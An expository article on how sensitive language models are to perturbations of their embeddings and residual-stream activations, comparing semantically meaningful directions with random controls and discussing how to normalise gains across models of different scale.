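# Semantically meaningful and random input directions in language models: which destabilise more, and how to compare them fairly

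## What it means to push a language model's input in a direction

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes a probability for every piece of text that could come next. In between, it represents the text as lists of numbers, called vectors. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can add a small vector to these, run the rest of the computation, and compare the result with the original. The added vector is called a perturbation, and it has a direction and a size. Some directions match a difference that people can name, such as past versus present tense or English versus French, but most do not.

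Researchers compare semantically meaningful and random directions for different reasons. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) treats sensitivity as a clue to how the model computes, because if the output reacts strongly to a direction, the model may be using it. Other researchers care about reliability, since a system whose output changes a lot under a tiny disturbance is hard to trust.

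### From text to probabilities

A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model stores one vector, called an input embedding, for each token in the vocabulary. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) gives 4,096 numbers as a common size for this vector, which makes each token a point in a 4,096-dimensional space.

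The embedding is the starting value of a running vector at that token's position, the residual stream. A model has a stack of layers, and each layer has two parts. The attention part brings in information from earlier positions; the other part, a small feed-forward network (MLP), works on one position at a time. In the notation of *From Directions to Cones* (2025), with x for the residual stream at one position, a layer carries out two additions:

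- x becomes x + Attn(x and the vectors at earlier positions)
- x becomes x + MLP(x)

Neither part overwrites what was there before. The value of the residual stream at one particular layer is an activation.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per token in its vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. With a vocabulary of two tokens, A and B, and logits of 1 and 0, the two powers are 2.718 and 1, so A gets 73.1% and B gets 26.9%. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 5 to both logits doesn't change them.

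### Why a push need not correspond to any text

The embeddings are a finite set of points in a continuous space. Changing a word in a prompt replaces one of these points with another. A small continuous push nearly always gives a point between them that is no token's embedding, so nobody could produce it by typing. For example, shifting the embedding of "cat" a thousandth of the way towards "dog" gives such a point.

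Deeper in the model the reachable set is much larger, because an activation depends on all the preceding tokens. But prompts of any given length are still finite in number, and there is evidence that activations from real text occupy a distinctive part of the space. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, compared real activations with artificial ones that they drew at random from a distribution with the same mean and covariance. They then measured how much longer each vector became on its way through a block of layers. Real activations mostly grew moderately, while the artificial ones shrank at many layers. At the best layer, this one measurement ranked a real activation above an artificial one between 96.5% and 99.7% of the time, depending on the model. So vectors that match real activations in their overall statistics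 can still be recognisably foreign to the network. (The models do cope: they typically go on writing coherent text after a push, which is the observation that Finlayson and colleagues set out to explain.)

A perturbation experiment is mainly evidence about the function the network computes near a real input. Applying the result to prompts that people write requires a further argument. The location of the push also matters, because a push to an input embedding passes through every layer, whereas a push to the residual stream at layer 2 skips the earlier ones. Much of the published evidence concerns early layers rather than embeddings.

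### Jacobian, gain and singular directions

Write f for the computation from the place of the push to whatever output the experimenter has chosen to watch. For a small push ε, as Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, set out,

f(x + ε) ≈ f(x) + Jε,

with an error that shrinks as the square of the push. J is the Jacobian, a matrix in which each entry records how fast one output number rises as one input number rises. The gain along a direction v of length 1 is ||Jv||, the length of the output change per unit of push. Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, study the same quantity in language models under the name "absolute directional condition number".

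The Jacobian J depends on the input x, so the same push can have a quite different effect on another prompt. In *Shared relations, specific choices*, Shu (2026) found that adding the same vector at the same strength to a middle-layer activation in Qwen2.5-1.5B had opposite effects on the choice between two answers in two families of prompts.

Every Jacobian has a set of perpendicular input directions, called singular directions, whose gains are its singular values. The one with the largest singular value has the highest gain of any input direction. For example, suppose a toy model has two input numbers and two logits, and its Jacobian J has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its singular directions are the diagonals (1, 1)/√2, with gain 4, and (1, −1)/√2, with gain 2. A push along the first axis, (1, 0), changes the logits by (3, 1) per unit, so its gain is √10, or about 3.16.

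To say how far the probabilities move, most of this literature uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For original probabilities p and new probabilities q it is the sum, over all tokens, of p × ln(p/q). It is zero when nothing has changed and rises as the new probabilities depart from the old. (For very small pushes it grows with the square of the push, at a rate that the Fisher matrix records for each direction.) Start the toy model at the logits 1 and 0 from before, and give it pushes of length 0.5:

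| Direction of the push | Gain | Probability of A afterwards | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1)/√2 | 4 | 73.1% | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 3.16 | 88.1% | 0.083 |
| (1, −1)/√2 | 2 | 91.8% | 0.153 |
| (−1, 1)/√2 | 2 | 39.8% | 0.228 |

The direction with the highest gain has no effect on the probabilities, because it raises both logits equally. This example is deliberately extreme, but the choice of output also matters in practice. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, found that the size of the Jacobian in image classifiers predicted test performance better when they used the probabilities as the output than when they used the logits. Opposite pushes always have equal gain, but in the last two rows of the table only one of them makes B the likelier token.

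All of this holds for pushes small enough that J approximates their effect well. Real activations often lie on an activation plateau, a region where small pushes hardly change the output.

### Random directions in high-dimensional space

An isotropic random direction is drawn so that every direction in the space is equally likely. In thousands of dimensions, such directions behave very differently from what we would expect based on three dimensions.

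The squared coordinates of a vector of length 1 add up to 1. If no coordinate is favoured, each squared coordinate averages 1/d, where d is the number of dimensions. Any fixed direction can serve as a coordinate axis, so the typical cosine between a random direction and a fixed one is 1/√d. *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents* (2026) calculates this as about 0.051 in 384 dimensions, so most random directions are within a few degrees of a right angle to the fixed one. In 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine is 1/64, or roughly 0.016, which is less than one degree from a right angle.

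The average gain follows in one more step. The squared gain along v is the sum, over the singular directions, of the squared singular value times the squared cosine between v and that direction. Each squared cosine averages 1/d. Hence

mean squared gain = (sum of the squared singular values) / d.

In the toy model, the mean squared gain is (16 + 4)/2 = 10, so the root-mean-square gain is 3.16. Novak and colleagues derive the equivalent result for random noise. The expected squared change in the output is the noise's variance times the sum of the squared entries of J, and that sum equals the sum of J's squared singular values.

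Islam and colleagues computed the singular values for Llama-3.1-8B on the prompt "The capital of France is", from the 4,096-dimensional embedding space to the model's final hidden state. The highest was 615.3, the next 386.9, the fiftieth 31.1, and the last practically zero. They do not give the average, but because the values are in descending order, the root-mean-square gain of random directions must lie between about 11 and 53. The top direction therefore has between 12 and 54 times the gain of a typical random one. The gap is this large because the singular values fall steeply. These figures come from one prompt in one model, and the output is a hidden state rather than probabilities.

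*Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) had earlier studied the same geometry in image classifiers, examining how long a push must be to change the predicted label. It showed that in d dimensions a random push must be about √d times as long as the shortest one that works, provided the boundary between labels is not too curved. At 4,096 dimensions that is a factor of 64. The factor falls to 10 if someone picks a random subspace with 1% of the dimensions and searches inside it for the shortest push that changes the label.

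Random directions are a weak baseline for measuring sensitivity, because nearly all of a random push lies along directions to which the network barely responds. A direction can exceed this baseline because it carries meaning, or merely because it lies where real activations vary, and telling these apart requires a more carefully chosen control. Dividing a direction's gain by the root-mean-square gain of random directions gives its relative gain, which helps when comparing models that differ in scale.

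### Two claims that are easy to run together

The claim that meaningful directions have higher gain than random ones neither implies nor follows from the claim that the directions of highest gain are meaningful, though people conflate the two.

Suppose a model has 100 input dimensions and J stretches each axis separately. One axis, which corresponds to nothing anyone can name, has gain 10. Two axes, for tense and sentiment, have gain 5, and the other 97 have gain 1. The squared gains sum to 247, so the root-mean-square gain of random directions is √2.47, about 1.57. Tense and sentiment each have more than three times that gain, so the meaningful directions outdo random ones, even though the most sensitive direction in the model is the axis with no nameable meaning.

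The reverse failure is also possible. Suppose the direction for language has a gain of 10, twenty other nameable directions have a gain of 0.2, and the remaining 79 have a gain of 1. The direction with the largest gain is then meaningful, but the other twenty meaningful directions have gains well below the random figure of 1.34.

The first of these cases can easily occur in high dimensions, because a single direction with a very high gain raises the random average by only that gain divided by √d. Many other directions can therefore have gains far above the average but far below the highest. On the Llama prompt above, any direction with a gain over 53 would exceed the average for random pushes, but it could still have less than a tenth of the highest gain.

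The claims also call for different experiments. To test whether meaningful directions are unusually sensitive, a researcher starts with a list of concepts, finds a direction for each, and measures the model's response. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports a result of this kind for residual-stream activations in GPT-2. It uses derivatives of the model's loss (its prediction error) and concludes that the output is especially sensitive to changes along feature directions. To test whether the most sensitive directions are meaningful, the researcher must first search for the directions with the largest effect and then work out what they represent.

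In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) note that earlier searches for sensitive directions found interpretable ones, and take this as one reason to expect directions that carry features to be privileged. That seems a fair reason to run the experiment, and they do go on to test candidate features directly. The search results alone would be a poor substitute for that test, because a search that returns ten interpretable directions shows that some meaningful directions are very sensitive, but not how sensitive the thousands it did not return are.

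### What counts as destabilising

"Destabilise" can refer to at least four outcomes, and a push may bring about one without the next.

The weakest effect is a changed hidden state, meaning that some later activation moves. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim mainly measure this by how far the residual stream moves at the second-to-last layer after a push at an early layer. A push can also change the token probabilities, which Lee and Heimersheim track with the KL divergence. Mabrok notes that two hidden states close together in ordinary distance may lead to very different token probabilities, and that two far apart may lead to similar ones, as the top row of the toy table illustrates.

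Another measure is whether the model's answer changes, which depends on which token is most probable. With two possible tokens, a push that lowers the leading token's probability from 51% to 49% changes the answer, although the KL divergence is only 0.0008. A push that lowers it from 99% to 80% does not change the answer, although the KL divergence is 0.18, more than two hundred times as large. This measure therefore makes the model look fragile wherever it was nearly undecided before the push.

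We can only tell whether an answer is wrong by checking it against something outside the model. In the toy table, the last push switches the leading token from A to B, which corrects the model's answer if B is correct.

When a meaningful push has a larger effect, whether that is a fault depends on whether the correct answer should have changed. Shu's experiments use pairs of facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue". Changing the question from Lina to Niko should change the answer from red to blue, even though the facts stay the same, so a competent model responds strongly to this small edit. If the question about Lina is reworded without changing its meaning, the answer should still be red, and a model that switches to blue has a fault. Both edits move the input along some direction, and a gain or KL divergence alone does not distinguish them.

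## Choosing the meaningful direction and the random one to set against it

There are several ways to produce both meaningful and random vectors, and the choice can determine the result of a comparison between them. In GPT-2 small, which has a 768-dimensional residual stream and was used in much of the early work, an apparent advantage for meaningful directions mostly vanished when the researchers changed the control.

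### Directions that are supposed to carry meaning

To compute a contrastive direction for a concept, the researcher collects two sets of prompts that differ in that concept, averages the activations in each set at a chosen layer, and subtracts one average from the other. *Finding features in transformers* (2026) does this for English and Mandarin, Python and Haskell, and male and female. Averaging matters because any two activations also differ in ways unrelated to the concept. Suppose the difference within each pair of prompts is the concept's vector plus an unrelated remainder. Averaging over N pairs keeps the concept's vector and shrinks the remainder by a factor of about √N, so with 100 pairs, a remainder that started out three times as long as the concept's vector ends up at about 0.3 times its length.

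Averaging also keeps anything else that all the pairs have in common, so a direction can be mislabelled. *Correctness Is a Direction* (2026) compares two directions computed from questions with right and wrong answers. The contrastive direction sets right answers against wrong ones. The other, which the paper calls the standard direction, mostly reflects whether the text contains an answer at all. Used to choose between candidate answers in Gemma-2-2B, the contrastive direction was right 66.5% of the time and the standard direction 27.6%, while the model scored 44.4% without either. Yet the standard direction had the higher signal-to-noise ratio, 27.2 against 10.1, so a direction that stands out clearly in the activations may still be mislabelled.

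A quicker method needs no concept at all. Take the activation x of the text under study and the activation y of some unrelated text, and push along y − x. Heimersheim and Mendel (2024), in *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, used these as "poor man's feature directions". The justification is the linear representation hypothesis, on which an activation is roughly a constant b plus a sum of feature directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by the strength f of that feature in the text:

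x ≈ b + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, and therefore y − x ≈ Σ (fᵢ(y) − fᵢ(x)) dᵢ.

The constant cancels and leaves a blend of features, about half of them with a minus sign. Heimersheim estimates that the blend contains a couple of hundred features. It is hard to call such a blend meaningful, since nobody could name what it stands for.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on a model's activations. One half turns an activation into a long list of numbers, called latents. The other half multiplies each latent by its own fixed vector and adds up the results, which gives an approximate copy of the activation. A latent's fixed vector is the direction to push along. The training rewards accurate copies and penalises large latents, which keeps nearly all of them at zero. The average number of non-zero latents is the SAE's L0, so a lower L0 means a sparser SAE. This method needs no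 labelled prompts, but somebody has to work out afterwards what each latent stands for. Heimersheim also worried that an SAE might find a latent for a concept that is common in the text, whether or not the model uses that concept.

At the input, the natural choice is a step from one word's embedding to another's, such as the embedding of "dog" minus that of "cat". A full step ends at a vector that appeared in training. But the step includes every difference between the two words, such as how common they are, and like y − x, it subtracts the starting point.

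### Controls, and what each of them rules out

| Control | How to build it | What a stronger effect than this control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Isotropic random | Draw every coordinate independently from the same normal distribution | Any push of this size would have done as much |
| Covariance-matched random | Draw two artificial activations from a normal distribution with the mean and covariance of real ones, and subtract | The direction stands out only because real activations vary along it |
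| Random difference | Pair up activations from unrelated prompts and average the differences | Subtracting and averaging real activations is enough, even without a shared concept |
| Principal component | Find the perpendicular directions along which real activations vary most | High variance alone is enough |

Replacing isotropic random directions with covariance-matched ones can greatly change how a meaningful direction compares with random ones. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and the covariance matrix describes this pattern. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 dimensions hold 90% of the variance, and that the gain is 5 along each of those ten and 1 along each of the other ninety. Isotropic random directions then have a root-mean-square gain of 1.84, while covariance-matched directions have one of about 4.7, because roughly nine-tenths of their squared length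 falls in the ten high-variance dimensions. A direction for tense that lies within those ten has a gain of 5, which is 2.7 times the isotropic figure but only 6% more than the covariance-matched one. The factor of 2.7 in this example is not due to tense, since any direction within the high-variance dimensions would show it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim built 40 random-difference directions for their 2026 experiments. They call these their most stringent non-feature baseline, because a random-difference direction lacks only the shared concept that a contrastive direction has. Random-difference directions closely resemble covariance-matched ones because, by the central limit theorem, the average of unrelated differences approaches a draw from a normal distribution with the covariance of the real activations as the number of differences grows.

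All the controls that follow the activations' covariance carry some meaning. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the difference between two unrelated activations is a mix of features. If a contrastive direction destabilises the model more than such a difference does, this suggests that a perturbation concentrated on one concept has more effect than one of the same size spread over hundreds, which is a narrower claim than "meaning matters". Principal components can carry meaning too. One of the few with very high variance could easily correspond to something like the language of the text, so if a concept direction and a top principal component have equal effects, the result is hard to interpret.

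Some experiments need a control suited to the purpose of the push. *Many Perturbations, Shared Failure Dynamics* (2026) studies corrective pushes, which are meant to bring a disturbed activation in a Gemma model back towards its undisturbed value. Random pushes of equal length badly disrupted answers that had been safe, so doing better than them was weak evidence that a correction worked. The paper therefore also tests corrections taken from other examples. Those from the same family of examples did far less damage than random pushes, though an example's own correction still reduced the disturbance more on average. The paper acknowledges that this last comparison is confounded, because an example's own correction points directly towards its undisturbed activation and no other push of the same length could bring it closer.

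### The GPT-2 result and the subtracted activation

Heimersheim and Mendel took ten-token extracts from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and perturbed the residual stream of GPT-2 small after the first of its twelve layers, at the last token only. They pushed it either towards the activation of another text or towards an artificial activation drawn from a distribution with the mean and covariance of real activations. In all the cases they plotted, the push towards the real activation changed the output at a shorter distance. (Two activations at this layer were typically about 50 apart.) The same happened when they moved the activation along a sphere to keep its length constant. They summarised each push by the distance at which the KL divergence passed 0.5. This measure separated the two kinds of push reasonably well, although Heimersheim remarked that the curves looked more distinct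 than the histograms did. He rejected isotropic directions as a baseline because the model was so much less sensitive to them.

The two had predicted this result from a theory about networks that store more features than they have dimensions. Such a network has to suppress small noise in each feature, so a push concentrated in a few features should overcome this suppression sooner than one spread over many. A reader of the post objected that the result would follow without this theory if the model behaves correctly and represents concepts as directions. Heimersheim partly agreed but thought some form of error correction was still necessary.

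Two months later, Lee and Heimersheim identified a problem with the directions themselves. A push along y − x adds y, but it also removes x. Suppose that x and y are perpendicular and both have length r. Then y − x has length r√2, and its cosine with −x is

r² / (r × r√2) = 1/√2 ≈ 0.71.

Half of the push, measured by squared length, goes into erasing the original activation. An isotropic random direction in 768 dimensions typically has a cosine of 0.04 with −x, so it erases almost none of it. Real activations share a nonzero mean, so they are generally not perpendicular. If the cosine between x and y is c, the figure of 0.71 becomes √((1 − c)/2), which is 0.5 when c is 0.5.

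The erasing matters more as the push gets longer. Each layer of GPT-2 rescales the residual stream to a standard length before using it, so the layer's output depends mainly on the activation's direction. In the perpendicular case, a push of length r along y − x turns the activation by 67.5°, whereas a push of length r at right angles to x turns it by 45°. At a length of 1.41r, the push along y − x reaches y and turns the activation by 90°, while the right-angled push turns it by 55°. For pushes shorter than 0.41r, the push along y − x turns the activation less than the right-angled one does. So on this simple picture, the subtraction increases the effect of long pushes and slightly reduces that of short ones.

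To remove the subtraction, Lee and Heimersheim proposed "mixture" directions of the form y − z, where neither y nor z is the original activation. They built one version from real activations and another from artificial, covariance-matched ones. They then pushed the residual stream of GPT-2 small as it enters layer 6, at every position in 16,000 sequences of 128 tokens, which makes about 2 million tokens in all. The pushes went up to length 101, and two activations at this layer were 81.59 apart on average. Averaging the KL divergence over all tokens, they found that:

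- directions that subtract the original activation had more effect than mixtures, for real and for artificial activations alike
- among directions with the subtraction, real activations had more effect than artificial ones, as Heimersheim and Mendel had found
- among mixtures, the gap between real and artificial activations was minimal
- artificial mixtures had considerably more effect than isotropic random directions

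A rerun of these baseline comparisons on 15 million tokens gave the same results. According to a forum version of the same work, the effect of the subtraction also appeared in the KL divergence after pushes at layer 2, but it was tiny when measured by how far those pushes moved the activations at layer 11.

Heimersheim and Mendel's control also subtracted x, so the subtraction alone cannot explain why pushes towards real activations did better than pushes towards artificial ones. The newer comparison shows that the advantage depends on subtracting x. A plausible reason is that a long enough push along y − x, unlike one along y − z, lands on a real activation from another text, so the layers above receive exactly what that text would have given them at that position.

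In September 2024 Heimersheim added a note to the original post, saying he had become less confident in the result and that the baseline effects might largely explain it. That seems right, so the original finding provides little evidence about features. The replacement also has limits, because it rests on averages over millions of tokens. When Lee and Heimersheim looked at some individual curves, even the advantage of mixtures over isotropic directions was less clear.

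### Copying errors that looked abnormally harmful

The choice of control also changed a finding about SAEs. An SAE's copy of an activation is never perfect, so replacing the activation with its copy is a kind of push. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, replaced residual stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE copies and, for comparison, with random points at the same distance from the original. Over 2 million tokens, the SAE copies raised the KL divergence 2.2 to 4.5 times as much as the random points did, depending on the layer, and raised the model's prediction error 2 to 4 times as much. With SAEs trained on attention outputs instead of the residual stream, the factor for the KL divergence was smaller, between 0.9 and 1.7.

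Sparse autoencoder (SAE) reconstructions tend to have a smaller norm than the activations they replace, and Gurnee tested whether this explains why they disrupt the model's output. Shrinking the original activation by the same amount had almost no effect on the output, and restoring the reconstruction to the original norm did not help, so the disruption came from the direction of the error.

He was unsure how to explain this, and he listed the weakness of his own control among the possible explanations. He gave the example of a 1,000-dimensional space in which most activations lie in a 500-dimensional active part and the model mostly ignores the rest. An isotropic random push would have half of its squared length outside the active part. Since the KL divergence caused by a small push grows with the square of its length, the random push would do half as much harm as a push of the same length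 within the active part. For the same effect to produce a factor of 4.5, GPT-2 would have to ignore all but about 170 of its 768 dimensions. Both calculations assume that the model is equally sensitive throughout the active part.

One reader took the finding as tentative evidence in favour of SAEs. The reader argued that if an SAE has found the directions the model uses, its errors will fall along those directions and should do more harm than a random push, which moves only slightly along each of them. Gurnee replied that the data looked messier. For a few single tokens, he had compared the SAE copy with 500 random points at the same distance from the original activation. Many copies did about as much harm as the average random point, and many others did far more. The reader's account implied that the copies should always do more harm than nearly all the random points.

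Lee and Heimersheim repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap between SAE copies and isotropic random points. But pushes of the same length along mixture directions generally did about as much harm as the SAE errors. At layer 6, the SAE errors did almost exactly as much harm as covariance-matched mixtures, across SAEs of different sparsity. At other layers they were sometimes more harmful and sometimes less, and Lee and Heimersheim could not explain the variation. They concluded that the errors no longer looked pathological. Still, errors that do as much damage as realistic random noise give no sign that the SAEs preserve what the model needs.

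*Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* reports that a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector and over 90% of its length. Isotropic noise has no such relation to the activation it disturbs, which is another reason to doubt that it was the right comparison.

### How sparsity changes the effect of a latent

Lee and Heimersheim also pushed layer-6 activations along SAE latents, choosing latents that respond to some texts but were inactive in the sequence being tested. Latents from every SAE they tried had more effect on the output than isotropic random directions, which agrees with earlier work by Jack Lindsey at Anthropic. Latents from sparser SAEs had more effect, and whether they had more or less effect than covariance-matched mixtures depended on the SAE's type and L0. Someone who compared a single SAE with these mixtures could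 therefore have concluded either that meaningful directions have more effect than random ones or that they have less.

Lee and Heimersheim also tested "end-to-end" SAEs, whose training rewards copies that preserve the model's output. Their latents had less effect on the output than those of ordinary SAEs at a similar sparsity (an L0 of 27.5, against 30.9), although one might expect this training to give them a stronger effect. Lee and Heimersheim suspect that the end-to-end latents are closer to isotropic and so lie partly outside the region that real activations occupy. They also caution that equal L0 may not be a fair basis for this comparison, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at a given L0.

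The same kind of explanation could apply to the effect of sparsity. According to the forum version, latents from sparser SAEs may simply align better with the top principal components. Their stronger effect would then come from high variance, and would be little evidence that sparser SAEs find better features. Comparing these latents with principal components of similar variance would help separate the two explanations, but the published results do not include this comparison.

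These experiments cover one small model and are now mainly of historical interest. Their most lasting result is that even a carefully built control can pass one test and fail another. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) assembled artificial activations from SAE latents, but their performance in the sensitivity test did not carry over to a test for activation plateaus. Later work has adopted stricter controls, such as the random-difference directions in the 2026 study by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, which covers six larger models.

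### Matching a push across token positions

An experimenter can push at one position in a prompt or at all of them. The total length of the push is the square root of the sum of the squared lengths at each position. A push of length 10 at each of 128 positions has a total length of 113, while a total length of 10 spread evenly over the same positions gives a push of 0.88 at each. A fair comparison has to match both the total length and the number of positions. In the two GPT-2 studies, Heimersheim and Mendel pushed at the last token and Lee and Heimersheim at every token, so their distances are not directly comparable.

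If a researcher adds one contrastive direction at every token, the control should be one random direction added at every token in the same way. A fresh random draw for each token would be weaker for reasons unrelated to meaning, because attention forms weighted averages over earlier positions and independent random pushes largely cancel. In a plain average over 100 positions, a push with the same direction and sign everywhere keeps its full length, while independent random pushes shrink to about a tenth of theirs.

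Gurnee saw this risk in his own experiment, because SAE errors at different tokens might be correlated while his random pushes were independent. So he repeated the substitution at token 32 alone and followed the effect over the next 16 tokens. All the effects became smaller. But the SAE copy still did more than twice as much harm as the random point at token 32, and also at token 33 in every layer except layer 11, so correlated errors were not the main cause of the gap.

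In *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs*, Agarwal, Mavani and colleagues (2026) applied both kinds of random push to input embeddings, which few other studies do. They trained small language models with 384-dimensional embeddings, some in the ordinary way and some with an added penalty that should make the model more stable. In one test they added independent, normally distributed noise to each token's embedding. In the other they drew a single random direction for the whole sequence and moved each token along it by a random amount. They measured the damage by perplexity, which is roughly the effective number of equally likely options for each token.

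They warn that the noise levels in the two tests are not directly comparable, because one is a size per coordinate and the other a size for the whole vector. Converting them is easy, however. Independent noise of 0.15 per coordinate has a length of about 0.15 × √384 ≈ 2.9 at each token. That is very close to the setting of 3.0 for the shared direction, where 3.0 is the root-mean-square length. At these two settings, perplexity rose by the following factors:

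| Training text and model | Independent noise, length about 2.9 | Shared direction, length about 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103, ordinary training | 525 | 202 |
| WikiText-103, with the penalty | 181 | 136 |
| SimpleBooks-92, ordinary training | 338 | 128 |
| SimpleBooks-92, with the penalty | 91 | 57 |

For the ordinary models, independent noise did about 2.6 times as much damage as movement along a shared direction, even though the noise was slightly shorter. For the models with the penalty, the ratio was 1.3 on one text and 1.6 on the other. These are very large disturbances. An ordinary WikiText model has a perplexity of about 15.7 on clean text, so a 525-fold increase takes it to roughly 8,200. The vocabulary has 8,192 tokens, so the disturbed model does no better than one that gives every token the same probability.

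The two tests differ in how much the push varies in size between tokens, as well as in whether its direction is shared. With independent noise in 384 dimensions, nearly every token receives a push within 10% of the typical length. Along the shared direction, the amounts follow a normal distribution, so 38% of tokens receive less than half the typical push and may remain quite readable to the model. The amounts also have random signs, so they cancel in an average over positions much as independent noise does. Neither test therefore matches the case where a researcher adds a contrastive direction with the same sign and strength at every token, so we can't tell from these results whether such a push would do more or less harm than independent noise.

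## Putting models of different scale on one measure

Two perturbations of the same length are at least in the same units within one model, but not across models, because models can store their vectors on different scales. A raw gain therefore reflects both a model's sensitivity and the scale of its vectors.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, give 15 to 25 as the typical length of an activation in the middle layers of Pythia-410M, a research model with 410 million parameters. In four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, found last-layer activations mostly between 140 and 150 long. A push of length 5 is a fifth to a third of the first kind of activation and less than 4% of the second. (Some of the gap may come from depth, since every layer adds to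 the residual stream.)

Normalisation layers turn this difference in length into a difference in gain. As Budzinskiy, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Numerical stability analysis of large language models*, describe, recent models mostly normalise the residual stream on its way into each attention and MLP part. A common method, RMSNorm, computes

g ⊙ x / √(||x||² + ε),

which divides the vector by its length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number from g. The constant ε is tiny. An older method, LayerNorm, also subtracts the average coordinate first. If every entry of g equals c, the output of RMSNorm always has length c. A short push of length s at right angles to x turns the vector by an angle of s/||x||, so it moves the output by cs/||x||, and the gain is c/||x||. A short push along x has a gain of zero.

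Most language models normalise the residual stream before each attention and MLP block, and again before computing the logits. If we multiply all of such a model's input embeddings by 10, along with everything its attention and MLP blocks add to the residual stream, the normalisation layers remove the factor of 10 and the predictions stay the same. But every gain from the embeddings to the logits falls to a tenth of what it was, so comparing raw gains would make the rescaled model look ten times as stable as the original.

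Differences in width and output units also make models harder to compare. Noise of the same size per coordinate has a larger norm in a wider model. Islam and colleagues found a gain of 615.3 for Llama-3.1-8B by measuring movement in a final hidden state, which has no fixed scale, whereas the Euclidean distance between two sets of probabilities is at most √2.

### The relative condition number

A standard remedy in numerical analysis is to express both changes as fractions:

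relative condition number along v = ||Jv|| × ||x|| / ||f(x)||.

If this ratio equals 3, a push of 1% of the input's length changes the output by about 3% of its length. For the RMSNorm layer above, the ratio for a push at right angles to x is (c/||x||) × ||x|| / c = 1, whatever the length of x. In the model with the enlarged embeddings, J is a tenth as large and ||x|| is ten times as large, so the two changes cancel.

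Budzinskiy and colleagues rely on a similar cancellation when they bound the rounding error of a whole network. Rescaling the weights that write to the residual stream doesn't change their bound on the relative error, provided the stream grows in proportion, and they checked this with experiments on GPT-2. They also compared the condition numbers of LayerNorm and RMSNorm and found that neither is always less sensitive than the other.

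The relative condition number still depends on where zero is. In the two-token model from earlier, the logits were 1 and 0, so ||f(x)|| was 1. Adding 5 to both logits doesn't change the probabilities but raises ||f(x)|| to √61, or 7.8, which makes the model look 7.8 times as stable. Similarly, some input activations have massive outliers, a few coordinates far larger than the rest, which can determine ||x|| almost by themselves. The formula also applies the same factor to pushes along x and perpendicular to it, although a normalisation layer affects them quite differently.

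### Turning the vector by a fixed angle

An experimenter can avoid that last problem by keeping the vector's length constant and changing only its direction. To turn an activation h by an angle θ towards a perpendicular direction v, both h/||h|| and v having length 1, replace it with

||h|| × (cos θ × h/||h|| + sin θ × v).

Turning a vector h through an angle θ moves it by 2||h|| sin(θ/2), so a 10° turn always moves it by 17.4% of its length. Using a fixed angle cancels differences in overall length and removes the part of the push that only lengthens or shortens the vector. That part can be large for a direction such as y − x, which points partly back along x.

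Vardhan and Teja tested how much this separation matters by perturbing Pythia-410M at every token and at each of layers 8 to 15, on 281 sentences from Wikipedia articles. One perturbation turned the activation toward a random perpendicular direction, and the other lengthened or shortened it. Both moved it the same distance. The angles in this table are for an activation of length 20. The model's loss without any perturbation was 4.107.

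| Distance moved | Angle of the turn | Rise in loss from turning | Rise in loss from rescaling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9° | 0.368 | 0.009 | 42.9 |
| 5 | 14.4° | 3.757 | 0.700 | 5.4 |
| 10 | 29.0° | 7.061 | 3.262 | 2.2 |
| 20 | 60.0° | 7.750 | 5.433 | 1.4 |

The small pushes are the most informative. At distance 10, turning raises the loss to about 11.2, which is worse than giving all of Pythia's roughly 50,000 tokens equal probability (10.8), so there is little left to damage. In the last row, some of the "rescaled" activations may also have reversed direction, because shortening a vector of length 15 by 20 leaves it pointing backwards.

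The result reversed when Vardhan and Teja measured a different output. They gave the model 200 pairs of sentences, such as "The dogs run" and "The dogs runs", and checked whether it assigned the grammatical one a higher probability. It did so for 89.5% of the pairs without a push. At distance 5, rescaling reduced this to 69.1%, while turning reduced it only to 87.9%.

The result for loss held in OPT-1.3B, which uses LayerNorm, but reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm, where small changes of length did about five times as much damage as small turns. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the normalisation layer explains the difference. They may be right, but both kinds of normalisation give the same output when only the length of the input changes, so the formulas alone don't predict a reversal.

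Their comparison of model sizes has a weakness that matching by angle would fix. At distance 2, the ratio was 23.2 in Pythia-410M and 56.8 in Pythia-1.4B, which they take as a sign that direction matters more in larger models. But the ratio falls steeply as pushes get longer. If the larger model's activations are longer, a distance of 2 corresponds to a smaller angle, which alone would raise the ratio.

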